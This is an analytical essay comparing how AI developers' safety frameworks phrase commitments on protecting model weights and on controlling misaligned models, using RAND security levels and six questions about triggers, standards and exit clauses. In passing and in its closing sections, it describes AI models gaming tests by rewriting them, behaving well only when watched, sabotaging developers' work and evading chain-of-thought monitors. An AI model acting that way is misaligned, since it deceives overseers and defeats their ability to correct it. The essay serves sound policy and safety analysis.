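# How specific AI developers' security commitments are compared with their commitments on misalignment

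## What safety frameworks promise and what makes a promise checkable

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In these documents, developers repeatedly promise to stop thieves from copying their models and to stop the models themselves from acting against their developers' intentions. One might expect the promises about theft to be more exact, because information security is an older field with standards that developers can borrow, while the control of misaligned models is a newer one. Testing this requires first distinguishing the different things "exact" can mean.

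*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four parts. In the risk identification part, the developer describes how a model could lead to a catastrophe and how much risk it will not accept. The risk assessment part describes the tests the developer will run, the risk mitigation part matches safeguards to levels of danger, and the risk governance part explains how the developer will make its staff follow the policy. Alaga et al. define a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

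The commitments in these frameworks are conditional. Nobody knows in advance which model will first have a given dangerous capability, so the developer writes down what it will do if its tests show that a model has it. Deciding early helps because a company with a finished model and a launch date will find it hard to decide calmly whether to hold the model back.

### How the practice spread

METR, a research organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A month later the British government, about to host the first international AI Safety Summit, asked companies to publish their safety policies and released *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a list of practices to compare them with. Its suggestions,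 which were voluntary, included setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to particular safeguards at each threshold, and preparing to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a first version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Days after that, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. Signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The deadline seems to have worked, at least for companies that intended to comply. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which dates every public version of every framework, five companies had one at the end of 2024 and seven more published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025, though xAI published only a draft.

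Zhu's September 2026 list has the same twelve developers that METR counted in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight Seoul signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are IBM, which summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for on-device AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, still found no published framework in July 2026 at Z.ai (Zhipu's present name), DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and recommended that Mistral publish one.

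The text of safety frameworks has changed repeatedly, and Anthropic alone has issued nine numbered versions. Zhu traced 306 substantive changes to existing commitments at seven companies and judged that three quarters of them weakened a commitment, removed it or shifted it to another document. That fraction is approximate because language models did much of the coding, with one author adjudicating, but Zhu reproduces the before-and-after passages verbatim. Anyone who asks what a company has promised therefore needs to specify the version.

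### Weights, theft, misalignment and thresholds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as files on the developer's servers. The filters that block dangerous requests and the monitoring that catches abusers are separate from those files. An intruder who copies the weights to his own machine, for example by using an engineer's stolen password, can therefore run the model without filters or monitoring. He can also retrain it to remove any refusals its developer trained into it. If he steals the weights early enough, the developer may not have added any safeguards yet.

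A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer did not intend. For example, an engineer might ask a model to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the model might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. No one has stolen the model or used it maliciously. The frameworks are concerned with more serious cases, such as a model that behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues other aims when they are not.

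A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers further measures. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needed tighter security for its weights and stronger safeguards on its use.

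More frameworks cover weight security than misalignment, but the gap is smaller than a first count suggests. In December 2025, METR found measures for weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks, all but Naver's. Its table of covered threats lists misalignment or loss of control by name for only three, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. Several of the others listed a related threat, such as a model that automates AI research, and coverage has changed since then. Anthropic now has risk tiers for "sabotage and loss of control" in a companion compliance document, according to Zhu, and the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with provisions on loss of control. A framework can also cover a topic without making a precise commitment on it.

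### Six questions to put to a commitment

For that, one has to go through the wording sentence by sentence and ask:

1. What triggers the commitment?
2. What must the developer then do?
3. What counts as enough?
4. By when must it happen?
5. What exit clauses apply?
6. Who could tell whether the developer kept it, and from what evidence?

A commitment is specific if its wording answers the first three questions in advance. It is checkable if the answer to the sixth question includes someone outside the company. Timing and exit clauses affect both. A company can leave a duty with no deadline unfulfilled for years without breaching it, and a broad exit clause can let the company avoid a duty that is otherwise precise.

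In 2023, the UK government proposed a good test for triggers. A developer should tie a threshold to observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research came closer to passing this test in version 2.0 than in version 3.0. Version 2.0 referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", which gives observers a baseline and a rough multiple. Version 3.0 changes the baseline to "historical rates" and drops the multiple. In the same 2023 document, the UK government made a reasonable case for some looseness. The science of testing models is young and no fixed set of observations will catch every danger, so a developer who watched only its listed triggers might miss an important one. This is a reason to add judgment to the stated triggers,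 but a weaker reason to remove a number.

What a developer must do depends heavily on the verb in its commitment. Zhu ranks these verbs from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will", then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". Google DeepMind once wrote that its safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) "will" be updated through adversarial testing. It later wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both sentences describe nearly the same activity, but a company can break only the first commitment. Meta changed the action itself. Its old rule was not to release a model that crossed its "high" risk threshold, and its new rule is to deploy such a model with mitigations.

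Most commitments are vague about how much protection is enough. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. The threshold is loosely defined and the consequence is clear, but whether OpenAI has kept the commitment depends on what "sufficiently" means. Commitments to secure model weights can be more specific, because developers can cite a five-level scale of protection published by the research institute RAND.

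Deadlines can be dates, intervals or events. OpenAI ties its deadlines to events. It requires safeguards for a High model to be in place before deployment, and safeguards for a model at the next level, "Critical", to be in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Microsoft reviews its own framework at a set interval, which it lengthened from six months to twelve in 2026.

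The three leading developers have all written clauses that let them relax their commitments depending on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds to what competitors have already released. Anthropic's version 3.0 commits the company to delay development in certain circumstances, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Such clauses can be defended on the grounds that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one does not. But they also change the sixth question, since an outsider checking whether OpenAI has kept its word must now judge whether another company's safeguards were comparable.

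People outside a company often cannot tell whether it has kept its safety commitments. The first version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could help test its models. The second version keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed all twelve documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, write that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. Checking a promise requires both a clearly stated standard and access to the company's internal records.

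### What the 2024 rubric covers

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric so that governments, academics and civil society could grade safety frameworks. Only a handful of frameworks existed at the time. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that specify what the criteria cover. Graders can apply it through surveys, Delphi studies (rounds of separate grading with a discussion in between) or audits with access to confidential material. Some of the indicators match the six questions, but some of the questions have no matching indicator.

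| Question | Nearest indicators in the rubric |
|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Clarity, comprehensiveness |
| What must be done? | Clarity, comprehensiveness; ownership, for who must do it |
| What counts as enough? | Comprehensiveness, which includes pass/fail criteria for tests |
| By when? | None of its own; safety margins and revisions touch on it |
| What exit clauses apply? | None |
| Who could tell, from what evidence? | Implementation audits; inside the company, monitoring and oversight |

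The rubric's transparency criterion includes clarity and comprehensiveness. Clarity matters for a reason similar to the one behind the British test for thresholds, which is that two people can read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the developer has undertaken. To be comprehensive, a framework should have enough detail for a third party to implement it from the text alone, much as a scientist should be able to repeat an experiment from the published method. The external scrutiny criterion includes implementation audits, which Alaga and colleagues think should happen regularly, for example once a year. The compliance criterion includes monitoring, ownership and oversight, and concerns how the company itself holds its staff to the policy.

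The rubric's most serious gap for this comparison is that it has no row for exit clauses. Its date partly explains the gap, because the competitor clauses quoted above came later, OpenAI's in April 2025, Google DeepMind's in September 2025 and Anthropic's in February 2026.

Among the remaining criteria, credibility and robustness concern whether a framework would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it. Feasibility concerns whether the company could follow it, and empowerment whether the responsible staff have the resources and independence to do so. These criteria may matter more than precision, but a framework could earn an A on all of them without containing a single sentence that an outsider could check. The rubric also grades whole frameworks, and its designers acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and need expert graders. The six questions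 are narrower and easier to apply. They can be asked of a single sentence, which makes it possible to compare a promise about model weights directly with one about misalignment.

### Specific is not the same as strong, binding or kept

A specific commitment can still be weak. Until June 2026, xAI's framework set a numerical condition for deploying a model: a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. This commitment had a trigger, an action and a standard, and anyone with the model and the benchmark could check it, but a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. Because it concerned a model's honesty rather than the security of its weights, it also shows that commitments on misalignment can be numerical. In June 2026 xAI replaced the figure with a general criterion of acceptable risk that includes an unspecified margin, so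 readers can't tell whether the commitment is now stronger or weaker.

Anthropic's version 3.0, by contrast, makes an ambitious promise that is hard to check. If the company is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, "we will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", and it will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. Few companies in any industry have offered to halt their main business on such grounds, but the text doesn't specify how strong the argument must be. The Seoul pledge was similarly ambitious. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported it as a promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks the companies cannot mitigate, which leaves open when a risk counts as mitigated.

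California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law does not dictate which standards or methods the framework must contain, but a company has to follow the ones it writes down (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law covers both misalignment and security. A California Assembly committee analysis lists a model that evades its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, and the exfiltration of model weights among the possible critical incidents. Because companies choose the wording, a vague promise can be fully binding but hard to enforce. If a company promised a "strong" argument, for example, a prosecutor would have to prove that its argument was not strong. This gives developers who fear enforcement a reason to write less precisely. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly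 counters that incentive by asking signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers.

Companies may also fail to do what their frameworks say. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary pledges by AI companies, which found that the companies had fulfilled them unevenly. They did best on measures that trace the origin of AI-generated content, such as watermarking, and worst on the security of model weights. Those pledges predate most of the frameworks, and the low score on security may partly reflect how little companies disclose about it. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat precise language about weight security as evidence that the weights are secure.

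### Two invented promises

Suppose a developer publishes two promises: "Two people must approve every copy of the weights" and "We will make a strong argument that the model will not sabotage our work."

The trigger of the first promise is an event, the making of a copy. A company that serves a model to the public constantly loads its weights onto new machines, makes backups and saves intermediate versions during training, and two people cannot approve each of these copies. In practice the rule would need to define "copy", probably as any transfer out of a protected environment. The required action is two approvals, which can be counted, but the promise doesn't specify whether a manager and her assistant would qualify. The approvals must come before the copy, but the rule has no start date. It also has no exit clause, so even an emergency transfer with one approval would be a breach. A sensible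 drafter would add an exception and require the company to record each use of it.

An auditor with access to the company's records of copies and approvals could check that each copy had two approvals, and a single copy without both would show that the company had broken the rule. Members of the public could not check this, because the records are private. Even the auditor would find no entry for a thief who got around the log, so the promise is much easier to check for authorized copying than for the theft it is meant to prevent. Whether two approvals would stop two colluding employees, or one intruder with two stolen accounts, affects how strong the rule is but not how specific it is.

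The second sentence has no trigger. It could apply to every model or only to the most capable, and it could apply before training, before employees start to use the model, or before release. The action is to make an argument, which is observable, but the sentence does not mention an audience or publication. The standard is "strong", which is not defined. One engineer may think that a thousand tests without sabotage make a strong case, while another may object that a model able to recognize a test would behave well in all thousand. Nothing in the promise settles which of them is right. The sentence also has no deadline and no exit clause. The company hardly needs an exit clause, since it judges the strength of its own argument and would be in breach only if it ruled against itself. If the company publishes the argument, an outsider could confirm that it exists and form an opinion of it.

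Much of this vagueness comes from bad drafting and would be easy to fix. The company could promise to publish its argument, along with the verdict of named outside reviewers, before any new model may change the company's training code. That promise would have a trigger, a deadline and someone who can judge whether it was kept. But the argument would still have to be "strong", and redrafting can't make that word checkable. To replace it, the company would need an accepted method for inferring from test results how a model will behave in untested situations.

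The pair is also an unfair comparison, because it sets a good security promise beside a poor one on misalignment. A developer could as easily write "we will protect the weights with security appropriate to the risk", which is as unclear about what counts as enough as the sabotage sentence is. It could also guard against a misaligned model by promising that "no change that the model proposes to our training code takes effect until a human engineer has approved it". This promise is as specific as the two-signature rule, and an auditor could check it against the same kind of records. Both are specific because they regulate what people and computers do around the model and make no claim about what the model will do.

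## What developers promise about protecting model weights

Few real promises about model weights resemble the two-signature rule. A developer can define its security by the attackers it intends to keep out or by the controls it will run. A promise to stop criminal gangs sets how much protection is enough, but an outsider could test it only by attempting the kind of attack a gang would. An auditor can check whether a developer requires two approvals, as promised, but not which thieves that requirement is meant to stop. Google DeepMind mostly names attackers, while OpenAI mostly names controls. Anthropic has tried both and now relies largely on published explanations of what it does.

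### The RAND scale

Developers usually specify a type of attacker by citing the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND sorts attempted thefts into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company has reached a level if it could probably stop most attempts in the matching category.

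| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Sample controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Strong passwords, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights, no copies on laptops |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Few central copies, no access by one person acting alone |
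| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | Weights isolated from other systems, hardened data centers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data |

The last column gives examples of the controls each level needs, in addition to those for the levels below it. The list is far from complete.

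The categories describe operations, so the same intelligence service might mount an OC4 operation against one company and, if its government wanted the weights badly enough, an OC5 operation against another. The steps between categories are uneven. An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, but the help of a state probably matters more than the money, because a state can shield its hackers from prosecution and intercept communications.

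SL3 requires a different kind of control, because encryption and passwords do little against an employee who has a legitimate reason to use the weights. The company has to set up its systems so that no employee can copy them alone. At SL5 some of the controls are physical. For example, the only line out of the building might carry one megabit per second. That is enough for a great deal of text, but copying a terabyte of weights would take about three months, during which someone might notice.

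For each security level, RAND describes sample controls, which it calls benchmarks. A developer that cites "level 3" could be committing to withstand the kind of attacker that defines the level, to implement the benchmarks, or both.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind takes from RAND's security levels only the kind of attacker each level is meant to stop. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of its main capability thresholds. A note explains that these levels refer to RAND's goals and principles and not to its benchmarks, which RAND did not intend as a compliance standard. Google expects the concrete measures at each level to "evolve substantially". This position is reasonable, since a list of controls from 2024 might already be out of date, but it means that nobody can hold the company to any particular control.

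The three misuse thresholds concern cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For all three, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which it introduced in April 2026 and which is not on RAND's scale. Google takes RAND's level 2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These "may include" background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider risk team, checks of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response.

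Insiders and well-resourced criminals are roughly the attackers that RAND assigns to level 3. Google still keeps level 3 separate from level 2+ and reserves further measures for it, including some that prevent one person from gaining access alone. Readers can infer that level 2+ should stop some OC3 attacks and that level 3 should stop more, but they can't tell how many more.

Google argues for stopping at 2+ in each area. On weapons, it says the people who would gain most from a model's help have few resources and are unlikely to be able to carry out an OC3 theft themselves. But a more capable group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and Google accepts that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging. On cyberattacks, it concedes that states might want the weights but expects automated defenses to limit the harm. On manipulation, it argues that the harm would develop slowly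 enough for society to respond. In each case, Google weighs the risk of theft against what it calls costs to innovation, since tighter security slows down the people who work on the models.

Google recommends stronger security for models that speed up AI research. A model that has substantially accelerated AI progress calls for level 3, because a thief could use it to build more powerful models. Google does not recommend level 4 here, reasoning that the acceleration would come from a whole system of models and workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less. Level 4 applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A thief with enough computing power might soon use that model to reach capabilities well beyond every other threshold. The sample measures for level 4 include isolating the weights and strengthening data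 center security. Google adds that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

Google calls these levels recommendations, and its rules for accepting risk let it proceed without meeting them. Once a model reaches one of these thresholds, Google may continue to develop or deploy it if the weights have the recommended security. It may also continue if it otherwise judges the security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the dangers.

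Suppose that Google and two competitors each have a model that can automate AI research, and that all three protect it at level 2. Google recommends level 4 for such a model, but its rules would still let it cite the competitors' security to judge its own adequate. Competitors with the same rule could cite Google's security in the same way. All three companies would then be two levels below Google's recommendation without having broken their own frameworks.

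Google's defense is that one company's security does little for society if a thief can take an equally capable model from someone else. This argument is strong when a comparable model's weights are already public. It is weaker when the other companies' models are just as poorly protected, because each additional poorly protected model gives thieves another place to try. Google also doesn't commit to announcing when it has relied on this comparison with other companies.

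Google calls the tier below its main thresholds Tracked Capability Levels. One of these levels covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Google doesn't name a security level for this tier and asks only that security be adequate.

Google's framework sets stricter timing for protecting weights than for other safeguards. It requires measures against misuse only before external deployment, but its security conditions also apply to further development. This makes sense because a thief can take a model that the company never meant to release. Google notes that the same measures would help to stop a model from copying itself outside the company's systems.

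### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic once made a more detailed commitment than this. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the "ASL-3 Security Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

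To meet this standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers, which it listed as hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programs that attack widely without singling out a target. It didn't promise protection against state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic, or against about ten other groups with state-level resources that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The company reasoned that the model would add little to the harm these attackers could already do, and further testing was supposed to confirm this.

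Anthropic had to identify likely attacks, build access controls and monitoring to counter them, and plan for independent testing of those defenses. It expected this to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work in security or related jobs. The consequences of falling short were unusually clear. If Anthropic could neither meet the security standard nor put equivalent temporary protections in place, it would delete the weights and pause the training of any comparable or stronger model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether the standard had been met.

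The policy did not specify most individual controls. Anthropic's archive of earlier versions (Anthropic, 2026) includes a more specific list, from October 2024, of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Employees would need a hardware security key, a stated justification and another employee's approval to get temporary access to the weights. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would place fake model weights in its network to expose any intruder who accessed them. Specialists would sweep the offices for listening devices.

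This approval rule is the closest of Anthropic's published controls to the two-signature promise, but Anthropic called the whole list non-binding. It also kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers, a concern that limits how specific any public promise about security can be.

### The insider amendment of May 2025

Version 2.1 promised controls against most insider risk, but a footnote excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a senior engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard no longer covered a skilled system administrator who wanted to sell the weights for profit, or a junior employee recruited by a foreign state, though it still covered other employees. Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic activated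 ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the change as a minor revision and gives its reasons in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons scenario that worried the company involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights, which few employees would be capable of anyway. For models that automate research, the company thought the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which requires no theft.

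The argument about jailbreaks is plausible as a claim about likelihood, but it gives little weight to the difference in consequences. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it can't recall weights that an employee has posted online, and large numbers of people would then have the unguarded model it feared. The small number of capable employees is also limited reassurance, because any one of them could leak the weights.

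Anthropic's reasoning about research automation conflicts with Google's. Google asks for level 3 security at its acceleration threshold because a thief could use the model to make further progress. The two companies' thresholds differ, so each could be right about its own. But Anthropic's version 2.1 also required ASL-3 security at its research threshold, and the purpose of that requirement is unclear if theft was not the main danger there.

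Specific commitments also make it easier to see when a developer changes them. In this case, readers could see which attackers Anthropic had removed from its commitment because it had originally named them. If it had promised "appropriate protection against insiders" instead, it could have made the same change in practice without amending the text.

### What Anthropic now plans and what it recommends

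Version 3.0 replaced this structure in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest, keeps this division.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation to the industry |
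|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft won't make individuals or small teams much more dangerous |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND SL4 |
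| Automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development | Security close to SL4, and controls on insiders with the highest level of access |

In the first row, the plan and the recommendation are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet both. In the second row, the plan falls short of the recommendation. Anthropic would protect a model that can substitute for world-class weapons experts with at least the security it designed against criminals and untargeted state attacks, but it tells the industry that such a model probably needs something near SL4. Anthropic may well exceed its own minimum, but it hasn't promised to.

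The change is largest for automated research. For a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, version 2.1 required at least an "ASL-4" standard that would stop theft by states. Anthropic had not yet written that standard, so the requirement was less definite than it looked. Security against theft by states is now only a recommendation, but the recommendation is more demanding than before in one respect. It calls for controls that would restrain malicious employees up to and including the chief executive, whereas the May 2025 amendment had excluded any sophisticated insider from the threats ASL-3 had to protect against.

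Anthropic gives two reasons for the new approach. The first is the usual defense of competitor clauses, that a pause by one careful company may not make the world safer. The second is that it has found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", so it prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. The first reason explains why Anthropic won't promise SL4 unilaterally, but not why it couldn't promise a defined level between ASL-3 and SL4.

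Two commitments partly replace what Anthropic removed. First, Anthropic must describe its current security in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, then either keep to that description or report noteworthy deviations. (It calls the dated goals in its separate roadmap "not hard commitments".) Second, if a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This comparison with competitors can only raise Anthropic's security, whereas Google's can excuse weaker security than Google recommends.

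### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists security practices that the company "will require" for any model that reaches its High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It does not use RAND's levels or name a particular class of attacker. For self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI requires at the High threshold. OpenAI must have the controls in place while it develops the model, earlier than its safeguards against misuse.

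Some of OpenAI's practices are specific enough for an auditor to check. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication and use company-managed devices. OpenAI must log and review access. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, on-call staff must respond to security incidents at any hour, and outside auditors must regularly validate the controls. Other practices are closer to statements of attitude, such as the commitment to "embrace Zero Trust principles", which means no longer treating a device as safe merely because it is on the company's network.

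The list doesn't specify how much protection these measures should provide overall. OpenAI aligns its practices with general corporate security standards, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. A company can satisfy such standards and still have no defense against a determined intelligence service. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that nobody can evaluate a security level from principles like these, and that the list has too little on accountability.

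It is also somewhat unclear how binding the list is. It appears in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards and controls, which OpenAI warns readers not to treat as definitive. But the section on security uses "will require", and the main text refers to that section as the High standard. The most natural reading is that OpenAI has committed to the practices but may add to them or change how it carries them out.

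OpenAI sets tighter conditions than Google for lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor's safeguards fall short. Lowering its own must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises whether safeguards are sufficient, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

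The framework sets no standard for models at the Critical threshold, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model, in cybersecurity.

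The rewrite does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that month that OpenAI was still rating its models High or Critical, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safeguards introduced since July. OpenAI could still have followed its rule internally, because the rule obliges it to specify a Critical standard but not to publish one. Outsiders still can't look up what security the framework requires for its most dangerous models.

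OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 28 May, which it presents as an account of how it meets new laws. This document is less detailed than the Preparedness Framework about security in general but more direct about weights. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and restricts access with measures such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. The document doesn't specify how many people must approve which actions. OpenAI also designates it as its framework under California's Senate Bill 53, which obliges companies to follow what they publish. Its short description of existing practice may therefore have more legal force than the longer list in the Preparedness Framework.

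### The six questions applied

Google's security commitments include level 4 security for models that automate AI research. Anthropic's include maintaining its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI's include controlling access to High models.

| Question | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A model can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | A model can significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | A model reaches High in any of three areas |
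| What must be done? | Apply security aligned with RAND level 4 | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Limit access by job and need, require multi-factor authentication, log and review access |
| What counts as enough? | Stopping most standard operations by leading state attackers | Protection no weaker than before | Partly defined: authentication is required, but "strictly limited" access is open |
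| By when? | Before Google accepts the risk of further development or deployment | Continuously | During development |
| What exit clauses apply? | Google may judge other security adequate, for example if it matches that of comparable models, or favor open release | Specific controls may change, and Anthropic gives no guarantee against adaptive attackers | Requirements may fall if a competitor's safeguards are weaker, on three conditions |
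| Who could tell, from what evidence? | Google and those who test its systems | Staff with access to the controls; readers of Risk Reports, in part | Outside auditors with access to records; the public gets summaries |

Google's clause has the clearest standard but also the broadest exception. It defines adequate security by an attacker of known strength, which would make it a specific commitment if the exception didn't let Google replace that standard with a comparison it chooses.

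Anthropic's clause commits the company to keeping its protections at least as strong as they already are. This standard is clear to outsiders only to the extent that they know what those protections are. Deciding whether a replacement control is "equally or more robust" also takes judgment. If Anthropic replaced its fake weights with better monitoring, for instance, security experts might disagree about whether the change met the standard.

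OpenAI's clause is the easiest to audit. If an employee accessed a High model's weights without multi-factor authentication, that would be evidence that OpenAI had broken its commitment, and a log might record it. But passing the audit wouldn't show which attackers OpenAI's controls would stop.

Even if someone stole the weights of a model covered by its commitment, each developer might truthfully say it had kept that commitment. Google could say that the theft was an OC5 operation, which level 4 is not meant to stop. Anthropic could say that the thief was a sophisticated insider, a threat outside ASL-3's scope. OpenAI could produce records showing that every required control was running at the time.

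## What developers promise about misaligned models

None of the three leading developers cites a scale like RAND's when it writes about misalignment, so each has had to decide for itself which models to worry about. Google DeepMind watches for models that can evade oversight, Anthropic for models it relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work, and OpenAI for models that are good at hacking. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since rewritten their commitments. OpenAI has so far kept its wording but has had to defend its interpretation.

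### Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, dealt mainly with people who misuse models. Version 2.0, from February 2025, added deceptive alignment, which the company's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. To catch this early, the company would look for "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means reasoning about what steps would serve a goal. A model with a hidden aim would need this ability to work out, for instance, that behaving well in tests would get it released.

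Version 2.0 had two levels. A model reached level 1 when it could reason well enough to undermine human control if Google DeepMind took no precautions. The proposed precaution was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model reached level 2 when such monitoring was no longer enough. Google DeepMind did not expect monitoring to be enough in the long term if models got better at this kind of reasoning. It had no safeguard for level 2, and The Decoder noted that it was "actively researching approaches".

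Level 2 was an unusual threshold because it depended on a safeguard failing. Readers could learn from it which protection Google expected to lose. But Google might not notice the failure, because a monitor's record looks the same whether it missed a model's scheming or there was none to find. The company would need another kind of test, such as training a model to hide its intentions and counting how often the monitor caught it.

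Google kept both levels in version 3.0, from September 2025, but called the section on misalignment "illustrative only", set no criteria for accepting the risk and recommended no security level. It also left misalignment off its list of the areas where it thought severe harm most likely, saying its approach was exploratory. At level 1, monitoring "may be applied" to high-stakes internal uses. Google could therefore have found that a model had reached either level, deployed it without a monitor, and still followed its framework.

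The same version had a firmer rule for models that accelerate or automate AI research. Google required a safety case before releasing such a model or using it internally at large scale, and one factor to consider was the likelihood and consequences of misalignment. A misaligned model could therefore face this review only if it could also accelerate or automate AI research.

### The Stealth and Situational Awareness level

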